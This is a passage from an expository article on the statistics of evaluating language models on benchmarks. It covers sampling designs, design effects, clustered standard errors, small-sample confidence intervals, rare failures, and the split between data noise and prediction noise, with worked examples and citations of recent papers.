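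The risk is that items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, so the later ones add little information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measures the loss with the *design effect*, the variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling. For groups of equal size $B$, the paper gives the approximation

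$$1 + r(B - 1)$$

where $r$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that lies between groups.

Suppose the 10,000 tasks come from 1,000 software projects with ten tasks each, and the evaluator draws ten projects. With $r$ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. The standard error rises from 4.6 to 7.7 points, and the 100 tasks give the same precision as about 36 tasks drawn at random.

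Real groups can be much more uniform than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its rules. Across 30 models, the intraclass correlation averaged 0.896, which makes the design effect about 40. Several thousand questions therefore gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

Similar results within a group increase the error in cluster sampling but reduce it in stratified sampling, where every group is sampled and a few items are enough to describe a uniform one. The two methods are easy to confuse by name. Hernández-Orallo's example of "cluster sampling" has about 300 exercises in five groups of 20 to 110. He takes ten from each group and reweights the results by group size. Because he samples every group, this is stratified sampling with equal allocation and weights in survey terms. Someone who applied the design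 effect for clusters would conclude that the grouping had made the estimate worse, when it had probably made it better.

### Selecting for diversity

Hernández-Orallo's argument for diversity can also work without fixed groups, if the evaluator has a measure of how similar any two items are. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, build such a measure from text. A language model converts each item, including its correct answer or tests, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and items with similar content get similar embeddings. If $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, they look for the sample $A$ that maximises

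$$f(A) = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}$$

The total is the sum of every item's similarity to the closest item in the sample. The procedure builds the sample one item at a time, always adding the item that raises the total most. This doesn't always find the best sample, but it always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible total.

The selection is sensitive to how many of the similarities it uses. If it uses all of them, a central item is somewhat similar to almost every other item, so the first few choices account for nearly all of the total and later ones hardly matter. If it keeps only each item's closest neighbours, nearly all candidates look equally good and the order becomes largely arbitrary. Yao and colleagues chose the setting that worked best on the results of 12 models, so the tuning relied on model results even though the selection itself does not use them.

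In their tests on 35 benchmarks and 18 models, this method reproduced the full scores better than twelve alternatives. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, had less success with a method that selects as many items as possible without including any two that are too similar. On four benchmarks, random subsets of the same size came slightly closer, on average, to the ranking of models on the full benchmark.

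Their method also changes the mix of items. When it reduced a set of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, to 281, mathematics fell from 12.5% to 6.4% of the questions and biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. The unweighted score on such a subset estimates an average with different weights from the full set's. In the invented population, the score from a method that happened to choose equally from the three difficulty levels would approach 50%, as it does under equal allocation without weights.

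Horvitz-Thompson weights can't correct the error from a fixed selection procedure, because such a procedure gives each item a selection chance of either 1 or 0. Hernández-Orallo's argument suggests that the evaluator can instead weight each chosen item by the number of items it represents. This works if the model does about as well on the chosen items as on the items they represent. But Kjorvezir and colleagues found that questions with similar embeddings tend to share a subject and difficulty level but are not interchangeable.

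The chosen items may also be unusual. One method, k-center, minimizes the largest distance from any item to the nearest chosen one. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that it often picks outliers. Suppose it picks oddly worded easy tasks, which the model solves with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9. Even with the right weights for the three levels, the estimate would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%, and repeating the selection would not reveal the error. Hernández-Orallo's objection to the most-common-first rule also applies to any fixed selection, because developers who know the method and have the items can work out the sample in advance.

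### Strata based on other models' results

Strata help most when they separate the items a model solves from those it fails, but the evaluator doesn't know which are which before the test. The evaluator can use other models' results as a substitute. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a small, cheap model answer every question ten times. They put the questions on which its answers all agree into one stratum and sort the rest into four more by how much the answers differ. They use the small model's consistency to approximate Neyman allocation for a larger model.

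Even if the small model is a poor guide, the weighted estimate is still right on average. Liu and colleagues prove this for any strata and any allocation, provided the sample includes at least one question from each stratum. But a poor guide can increase the standard error, as it did for the evaluator who relied on a stronger model's figures. To limit this risk, Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to the estimated standard deviation in each stratum. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong results is never above 0.5, so no stratum can be sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. With the same addition, that evaluator would have drawn 50 easy tasks, 37 medium and 13 hard, and the standard error would have been 3.6 points instead of 6.0.

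The gains were smaller on real questions than in the invented population. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 3,000 academic questions, proportional allocation reduced the average squared error to 91.4% of that of a simple random sample, and the approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%. Even using the larger model's actual standard deviations would have reduced it only to 82.8%. Liu and colleagues also gave each question its own selection chance and weight, but this did no better than simple random sampling. A question that the small model was confident about but the larger one found difficult had a low chance of selection and so a very large weight.

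An unbiased score requires the weights. Without them, what the score estimates depends partly on the other models' results. This may be a concern with a recent benchmark for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) test whether such agents can adapt when their environment changes. They take a task that an agent has solved, identify an assumption behind its solution, and change the environment so that the assumption fails but the task remains solvable. For example, they store log files in a different text encoding, so that an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing. The original and changed versions form a pair, and the drop in success rate between them measures how badly the agent adapts.

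Singh and colleagues produced 892 candidate pairs from three collections of tasks and kept 345 for the evaluation. They gave each pair five tags.

| Tag | Levels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the original task | easy, medium, hard | results of GPT-5.4-mini and Ministral-14B |
| Share of the success rate lost after the change | low, medium, high | results of the same two models |
| Plausibility of the change in practice | low, medium, high | ratings by GPT-5.5 |
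| Faithfulness of its implementation | low, medium, high | ratings by GPT-5.5 |
| Kind of mechanism | categories from a fixed list | GPT-5.5 |

They then sampled from the combinations of tags, a procedure they call joint stratification. Balancing each tag separately could produce a set in which, say, all the hard tasks had implausible changes. Sampling from the combinations guards against this, but the first four tags alone allow 81 combinations, and the kinds of mechanism divide these further. The smallest of the three final sets has 87 pairs, so it can include only a few pairs from each combination and may miss some combinations entirely. If it misses any, the condition in Liu and colleagues' proof no longer holds.

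The description of the procedure doesn't give the number of pairs from each combination or any weights to restore the original proportions. The pairs seem to have stayed about as realistic. On a scale of 1 to 5, average plausibility went from 3.75 to 3.73 in one collection, from 3.81 to 3.78 in another and from 3.74 to 3.83 in the third. But these averages don't show the mix of difficulty levels, which probably affects the success rates more than plausibility does.

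GPT-5.4-mini helped to define the strata and is also one of the seven models in the evaluation. This overlap could affect the scores, as an example from the invented population shows. Suppose model A has solved 7,000 of the 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator draws 50 tasks from those it solved and 50 from those it failed. A's recorded score on this set is 50%. Model B has the same chances as A at each level of difficulty, and so the same true score of 70%. On average, B would solve about 80% of the tasks A solved and 46% of those A failed, so its expected score is 63%. Weighting the two halves by 0.7 and 0.3 would bring both scores back to 70%. Running A again would also remove the gap between the two models' scores here, because A and B differ only in luck. With real models, some of the gap would probably remain, because different tasks are hard for different models.

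On the first of the three sets, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell by 32.6 points after the changes, from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi-2.6's fell by 18.0 points, from 92.7% to 74.7%. If the sampling favoured pairs on which GPT-5.4-mini had done badly after the change, part of this difference comes from the selection. The selection may instead have helped GPT-5.5, another of the seven models, because Singh and colleagues kept only pairs in which it had solved each version at least once in eight attempts. Weights could not correct for this, because pairs that did not meet this condition had no chance of selection.

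Singh and colleagues conclude that a model that does better on the original tasks does not necessarily adapt better. Stronger evidence for this comes from two models that were not used in the selection. On the same set, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than Grok-4.20 on the original tasks (78.6% to 71.9%) but lower on the changed ones (29.4% to 35.5%).

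## When repeated samples converge, and on what value

Suppose two laboratories want to estimate the model's score on the invented population of 10,000 tasks. Both sample at random, but only from tasks that a computer program can mark, which include all the easy tasks, half the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Their frame therefore contains 6,000 easy and 1,500 medium tasks, and the model's expected score on it is (6,000 × 0.9 + 1,500 × 0.5) / 7,500 = 82%. If each laboratory draws 1,000 tasks, their scores will usually be within 3 points of each other, and they may well conclude that both measured the model accurately, even though its true score on the full population is 70%.

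More tasks would only make the laboratories more confident. With 5,000 tasks each, their scores would be even closer together, and if each ran the whole frame, both would get about 82%.

Statisticians say that an estimate converges if it settles on one value as the sample grows. This estimate converges on 82%. People also say that samples converge when separate samples of the same size agree with each other, which only means that the standard error is small. Samples can also agree on the order of several models while the scores still vary considerably.

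Laboratories can also agree on the wrong ranking. Suppose they test a second model, which solves easy tasks with probability 0.85, medium ones with probability 0.5 and hard ones with probability 0.7. Its true score is 73%, which is higher than the first model's, but its expected score on the frame is 78%, which is lower than the first model's. With 1,000 tasks, both laboratories would nearly always rank the second model below the first.

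The ranking of models often settles with far fewer test items than their scores do. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of school mathematics problems in 15 languages. It has 100 templates per language, and a program makes 20 variants of each by changing details such as names and numbers. Ten templates ranked the models in nearly the same order as all 100, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But the standard error of one model's score in one language was 7.3 points with ten templates and 2.3 points with all 100. Halving the 2.3 points would take about 400 templates.

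The correlation has to reach 1 at 100 templates, because Enevoldsen and colleagues compared each smaller set with the full set. It therefore measures how quickly samples approach the model ranking given by these 100 templates, which may differ from the ranking over all such problems. The models also ranged from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, and models that far apart in size are fairly easy to rank.

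Laboratories can also share a source of error other than the frame. Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge to mark the answers, and a judge may favour some systems over others. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judge models give marks from 0 to 5 to the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of the systems' marks that reflects consistent differences between systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance that comes from particular judges favouring particular systems. As the number of items grows, the reliability of marks from a single judge approaches

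$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

The number of items doesn't appear in this expression, so adding items cannot raise the limit. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, the limit was 0.60 for the full panel, which included a deliberately weak judge, and 0.798 for the six current judges, both below the conventional threshold of 0.8 for reliable measurement. Two laboratories that used the same judge could agree closely on a ranking that another judge would change. This problem seems to arise mainly when judges mark each answer separately. When they instead chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.986.

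### How fast the standard error falls

With independent random draws, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. At a true score of 70%, it falls from 4.6 percentage points with 100 items to 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.46 with 10,000.

Comparing two models on separate samples takes more items than people tend to expect, because both scores have errors. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

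$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

A gap is conventionally considered statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, so an observed gap of 2 points needs a standard error of at most 1.02 points. If both models score about 70% on $n$ items each, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.21 / $n$, which falls to 0.0102² when $n$ is about 4,000.

This calculation starts from an observed gap, but an evaluator planning a test can only guess the true gap. If the true gap is 2 points, the observed gap will fall below 2 points about half the time, and a test with 4,000 items per model would then miss the difference. The chance of detecting a true difference is the test's *power*, and researchers often aim for 80%. To reach 80%, the evaluator replaces 1.96 in the calculation with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which roughly doubles the number of items needed.

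| Gap between the models | Items per model for an observed gap of this size to be significant | Items per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 | 330 |
| 5 points | 650 | 1,300 |
| 2 points | 4,000 | 8,200 |
| 1 point | 16,000 | 33,000 |

Comparing two models usually takes fewer items if both are tested on the same ones. Even so, *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise.

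A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equally good, because the test may have been too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many items it takes to show that a compressed model, a version made smaller to run more cheaply, scores within 2 points of the original. It takes 2,164 items on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, but 749 on GPQA, although GPQA is harder. MMLU takes more because the compressed and original models got different results on 14.0% of its items, compared with 4.8% on GPQA. Detecting a 2-point difference would take more items than showing equivalence.

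### Sampling much of a finite population

The square-root law treats the population as endless. If it is finite and the evaluator never draws the same item twice, the error shrinks faster, because every item in the sample is one fewer left to guess about. OpenStax's *Finite Population Correction Factor* gives the textbook adjustment. For $n$ items from a population of $N$, it multiplies the standard error by

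$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

If the model's result on each of the 10,000 tasks is fixed, the finite population correction reduces the standard error for a sample of 1,000 only slightly, from 1.45 to 1.37 points. For a sample of 5,000, it reduces the standard error from 0.65 to 0.46, and for all 10,000 the standard error is zero. Making the population larger hardly changes the standard error. A sample of 1,000 tasks from a million has a standard error of 1.45 points, almost the same as for 1,000 from 10,000, although it covers 0.1% of the tasks instead of 10%.

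The finite-population correction is useful when a benchmark is fixed but marking it is expensive. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) studied whether language models changed their answers to election questions when told about the user's background or politics. People had to judge how much the answers differed, but the method needs these human ratings for only a random sample of each fixed set and uses cheaper ratings from a model for the rest. Because the fixed set is the population of interest, the variance formula includes the factor $1 - n/N$, where $n$ is the number of items rated by people and $N$ is the size of the set.

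An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions beyond the benchmark can't use the correction in this way. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the error into two parts: the gap between the sampled items and the finite population, and the gap between that population and the larger one it was drawn from. The correction applies only to the first gap.

For example, suppose an evaluator runs 500 items from a benchmark of 1,000, which is itself a random sample from a much larger population. At a true score of 70%, the corrected standard error for the first gap is about 1.45 points, and the standard error for the second is also about 1.45. Together they give

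$$\sqrt{1.45^2 + 1.45^2} \approx 2.05$$

This equals the uncorrected standard error for 500 items. The two parts always add up in this way because the correction removes exactly the variance between the benchmark and the larger population. An estimate for the larger population is therefore equally precise whether the 500 items came from a small benchmark or directly from the population.

The correction therefore suits benchmark accuracy but not generalized accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends treating the benchmark as fixed when comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed bank of items, but not when asking whether a training method narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, estimates generalized accuracy,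 so its scores have a standard error even though the models attempted all 1,000 tasks.

Intervals can also be too wide. Keller and colleagues found that the plain formula has this problem for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from sampling the items when no such sampling took place.

### Items that succeed or fail together

In a reading test with several questions on each text, the questions on one text form a cluster. With $m$ questions per text and a correlation of $r$ within a text, the design effect is again $1 + (m-1)r$. For ten questions per text and $r = 0.3$, the design effect is 3.7, so the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3.7}$, or about 1.9. A benchmark of 1,000 questions on 100 texts would have a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 1.4, the same as a benchmark of about 270 independent questions.

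In this example, writing more questions on the same 100 texts would soon stop helping and would never bring the standard error below 2.5 points, because the score would converge on the model's average for those texts. To reduce the error below that, the evaluator needs more texts.

Enevoldsen and colleagues saw this limit with their templates. Increasing the variants per template from five to ten reduced the standard error by 6%, and going from ten to 20 reduced it by only 3%. Adding more variants could have reduced it by at most another 3.4%, because 93% of the remaining variance came from differences between templates. They think variants that differ in structure, not just in names and numbers, would be more useful.

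Real clusters often differ in size, so Miller recommends estimating the effect directly from the results. For each cluster $c$, add up the differences between its questions' scores and the overall average score, and call the total $D_c$. With $n$ questions in all, the *clustered standard error* is, apart from a negligible correction,

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up, so $D_c$ is far from zero and the standard error increases. If the scores are unrelated, the differences partly cancel. With one question per cluster, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

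Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from a naive 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. An evaluator who used the naive error on DROP could easily mistake a chance difference of 2 points for a real one.

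Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster depends on how the researcher drew the sample or, in an experiment, assigned the treatments. They object to the common advice to cluster whenever it changes the result, so a large increase in the standard error doesn't by itself mean that the evaluator should use the clustered error.

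They illustrate this with a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. They randomly assigned the treatment to individual units and drew about 1% of the units, also individually, 10,000 times. The ordinary standard error averaged 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error averaged 0.051, about seven times as large, and its intervals contained the true effect practically every time but were so wide that they would hide many real effects.

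The ordinary standard error was right because every cluster was in the sample. If the population had contained 1,000 clusters and Abadie and colleagues had first drawn 100 of them at random, the clustered standard error would have been right. The data could look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to know how the sample was drawn to choose between the two.

For a reading benchmark, this usually favours clustering by text, since the evaluator wants to know about texts beyond those in the benchmark. The choice is less clear for MGSM. Clustering by question makes sense because its mathematics questions stand for many others, but whether to cluster by language as well depends on the conclusion. If the conclusion is only about the languages in the benchmark, there is no need, because the sample includes all of them. But an evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about other languages has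 a sample of only a few, and would be wrong to treat hundreds of questions in one language as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about languages in general.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results with finite variance roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well these intervals work with few results. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they simulated 200 sets of results on benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

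With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. They did worse on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also performed poorly.

The usual formula estimates the standard error from the observed score. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never fails. If it gets 19 right, the interval extends above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

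They recommend two alternatives for independent questions. The *Wilson interval* contains every possible true score $p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \leq 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed score. This formula calculates the standard error from each candidate $p$ instead of from the observed score. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 14 out of 20, it runs from 48% to 85%, while the usual interval runs from 50% to 90%.

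The other alternative is a *Bayesian credible interval*. The evaluator first treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates these probabilities with the results. After $k$ correct answers to $n$ questions, they follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + k$ and $1 + n - k$. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 99.9%.

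Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage, unlike the ordinary and clustered standard errors. This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian methods, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that those methods assumed. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones and often did better.

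They accept the usual intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. Their alternatives take almost no computation, so there is little reason not to use them on small benchmarks.

### When more items help too slowly or not at all

Even with a perfect frame and a random sample, a test may need far more items than anyone can run, which is a common problem when failures are rare. Suppose a company wants to know how often a model deletes a customer's records by mistake, and finds no failures in 300 randomly drawn tasks. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be about 1%. The exact two-sided interval that Bowyer and colleagues describe extends to 1.2%, because it puts only half of the 5% error probability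 at the upper end.

With no failures in $n$ tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tasks without a failure. If the company handles a million requests a week, even that rate could mean 100 deletions a week.

Agreement between laboratories gives little reassurance here. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a laboratory that runs 300 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and two such laboratories have a 55% chance of both seeing none.

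The problem is worse when a few failures account for most of the damage. Suppose the evaluator measures how much money the model's mistakes cost. On 9,999 of the 10,000 tasks the cost is $1, and on the remaining task it is $1 million. The true average is about $101 per task. A random sample of 100 tasks misses the expensive one 99% of the time and gives an estimate of $1. The other 1% of the time, the estimate is about $10,001. The estimate is right on average, but no sample of 100 gives a figure near $101. In most samples every result is $1, so the calculated standard error is zero and the evaluator sees no sign of the problem.

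If the evaluator can guess which tasks might be so costly, stratified sampling helps. Suppose 50 tasks involve large payments and the expensive one is among them. Testing all 50 and a random sample of the others would give the right average. An evaluator who can't guess has to test most of the population to be fairly sure of finding the expensive task. In an infinite population, the losses may not have a finite variance, which Miller's method requires. Without one, the square-root law fails, and if the average is infinite too, the estimate has no finite value to converge to.

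Populations can also change during the test. Suppose a company samples 100 customer requests a month for a year, while the share of easy requests falls steadily from 60% to 50% and the share of hard ones rises from 10% to 20%. The model stays the same, but its true score falls from 70% to 62%. The year's 1,200 results average about 66%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. This is a good estimate for the past year but 4 points too high for the requests now arriving.

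Sampling 1,000 requests a month would reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points and leave the 4-point error unchanged. But it would make it practical to discard the older results, because the latest month alone would give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.5 points. With 100 requests a month, that standard error would be nearly 5 points, so discarding the older results would gain nothing.

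All these cases still have a true value to estimate, at least at any one time, but there is no true value without a target distribution. Suppose two laboratories both sample from all 10,000 tasks, with no instructions on how to weight the results. One weights every task equally and its score settles on 70%, while the other weights every difficulty level equally and its score settles on 50%. Running more tasks would reduce both standard errors, but the scores would still settle 20 points apart. Whoever wants the score has to resolve the disagreement by choosing the weights.

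## Variation from the items and variation from the model's answers

If an evaluator tests the model on 100 randomly drawn tasks and then repeats the test with a new random draw, the score may change for two reasons. The new tasks may be harder or easier, which is *data noise*. The model may also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another, which is *prediction noise*. The standard error of 4.6 points for 100 tasks includes both, and the best way to reduce it depends on how much comes from each.

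The *law of total variance* separates them. Let $y_i$ be the model's result on one attempt at a randomly drawn item $i$, and $s_i$ its expected score on that item. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_i) = \operatorname{Var}(s_i) + \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(y_i \mid i)]$$

The first term is the data variance, which is large if expected scores differ widely between items. The second is the prediction variance, which is how much scores vary across repeated attempts at the same item, averaged over all items. If each attempt scores 0 or 1, the variance on an item with expected score $s_i$ is $s_i(1-s_i)$.

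In the invented population, the expected scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and their average is 0.7. The data variance is

$$0.6(0.9-0.7)^2 + 0.3(0.5-0.7)^2 + 0.1(0.1-0.7)^2 = 0.072$$

and the prediction variance is

$$0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.138$$

The data noise and the prediction noise add up to a variance of 0.21. Stratified sampling with proportional allocation removed all the data noise and left only the prediction noise, which had a variance of 0.138.

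The split also gives the standard errors for the two interpretations of a score described in the first section. Benchmark accuracy treats the 100 tasks as the whole population, so only prediction noise contributes, and the standard error of a single run is about $\sqrt{0.138/100}$, or 3.7 percentage points. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is 4.6 points.

### What repeated runs leave out

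Researchers often run a model on a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. Suppose a random sample of 100 tasks contains 55 easy, 30 medium and 15 hard tasks. The model's expected score on these tasks is 66%, and repeated runs typically land 3.7 points away from it. On a balanced sample, runs would scatter by the same amount around 70%. Because the spread is the same in both cases, it can't show that the first sample is too hard. Averaging a thousand runs would only estimate the 66% more precisely.

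A model that always gave the same answers would get the same score on every run on the same sample. If it solved 70% of the tasks, the standard error for 100 tasks would still be 4.6 points, all of it data noise.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by AI agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems, to measure prediction noise. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so they warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Every run used the same problems, so this variation doesn't include the uncertainty about performance on other problems.

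Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a small benchmark for agents, for basing their confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Training curves, which plot a model's score at successive stages of training, have the same limitation because every point comes from the same questions. A smooth curve can therefore look like stronger evidence than it is.

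Repeated runs can also fail to measure prediction noise if the service returns stored responses. When Anand first asked judge models to mark the same answers again, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical for this reason. If he had not checked the response identifiers, he would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

An evaluator can estimate data noise from the differences between items in the sample. With several runs per item, the usual method is to average each item's results and take the variance of these averages. But the averages still contain some prediction noise. With five runs per item in the invented population, their variance is 0.072 + 0.138/5, or about 0.100, which overstates the data variance by 38%. Wang therefore subtracts the remaining prediction noise. The correction matters most when comparing similar models, because the data noise may then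 be tiny.

### More items or more runs

With $n$ items and $K$ runs of each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_P^2/K}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the data variance and $\sigma_P^2$ the prediction variance. More items reduce both kinds of noise, while more runs reduce only the prediction noise. If every run costs the same and new items are free, the evaluator should therefore run each item once.

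Machine learning researchers commonly test a method on 20 problems with 10 repetitions each. Hernández-Orallo notes that 200 problems with one repetition each would give more information for the same number of runs. In the invented population, the standard error is 6.5 points for 20 tasks with ten runs each and 3.2 points for 200 tasks with one run each. He thinks researchers choose the less informative design because it suits their statistical tests and because repeating a run usually takes less work than preparing a new problem.

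The second reason is a good one if the benchmark can't grow. With 100 tasks, a second run of each reduces the standard error from 4.6 to 3.8 points, and five runs reduce it to 3.2. More runs can't reduce it below 2.7 points, because that much comes from the tasks.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 recent programming problems that 16 models attempted five times each with two prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with 41% in the invented population. The real models were more consistent from run to run, with a model passing all five times or failing all five times on about 80% of the problems.

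Zhou and colleagues also show that treating a model's 495 runs (five on each of 99 problems) as independent gives the wrong interval. It is about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on these 99. With the correct intervals for new problems, they could not tell apart the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

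If items are expensive to write or check, some repetition is worthwhile even when the benchmark can grow. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per item for a fixed budget:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_D^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new item}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

If a new task costs ten times as much as a run, $K^*$ is about 4.4 in the invented population. A budget that pays for 100 tasks with one run each would also pay for 78 tasks with four runs each, and the second design would reduce the standard error from 4.6 to 3.7 points. Running each task two or three times also lets the evaluator estimate the two variances in the formula, which isn't possible without repetition.

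Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature* (the setting that controls how random its answers are) to reduce prediction noise, because doing so may turn that noise into data noise or change the score. Suppose that at the lowest temperature the model always solves the easy tasks, always fails the hard ones, and always solves one half of the medium tasks and fails the other half. Its runs now all agree, but its true score has risen from 70% to 75%, and the data variance from 0.072 to 0.1875. With 100 tasks the standard error is 4.3 points, and repeating the runs can no longer reduce it.

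Wang found this kind of shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both settings.

### Comparing two models on the same items

If both models attempt the same items, the evaluator can use a *paired comparison*: subtract one model's result from the other's on each item, then calculate the standard error from these differences. For models A and B with expected scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the variance of the differences is

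$$\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both models. In that case, a sample with too many hard items lowers both scores, and much of this shared error disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that, if the errors are additive, the variance of the estimated difference is smallest when the models share as many items as possible.

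Pairing doesn't reduce prediction noise. When A makes a random error on an item, B is no more likely to make one, so the two prediction variances add. Pairing therefore works best when combined with averaging over several runs.

For example, let A be the usual model, and let B be the same except that it solves medium tasks with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. B's true score is 73%, 3 points above A's. The variance of the differences is about 0.275, of which 0.273 is prediction noise and 0.002 is data noise. Without pairing, the variance would be 0.407.

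The table gives the smallest gap that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The first column of figures covers A and B, with unlimited runs where the method includes averaging. The second gives Wang's estimate for typical pairs of models that solve about half of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems.

| Method | Invented population, 100 tasks | HumanEval, 164 problems |
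|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 12.5 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 7.2 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 10.3 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 0.9 points | 2 to 4 points |

On HumanEval, pairing or averaging alone reduces the smallest detectable gap by about a quarter, and using both reduces it by about two thirds or more. The reduction is even larger for the invented models because almost exactly the same tasks are hard for each of them, which is rarely true of real models.

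Wang's figures come from a method called *all-pairs comparison*. Wang calculates the paired variance for every pair of models on a benchmark and splits it into data noise and prediction noise wherever there are several answers per question. One error bar per model can't replace these calculations, because two similar models may have a small paired variance while each has a large one with a third model. The analysis covers more than 100,000 pairs and uses millions of question-level results. Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each question in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but only one per question for SWE-Bench-Verified, where the answers came from the public leaderboard.

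On most benchmarks, the total standard error of a paired difference between two models was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. A reader who knows only a model's accuracy and the number of questions can therefore estimate whether its lead over a similar model is significant.

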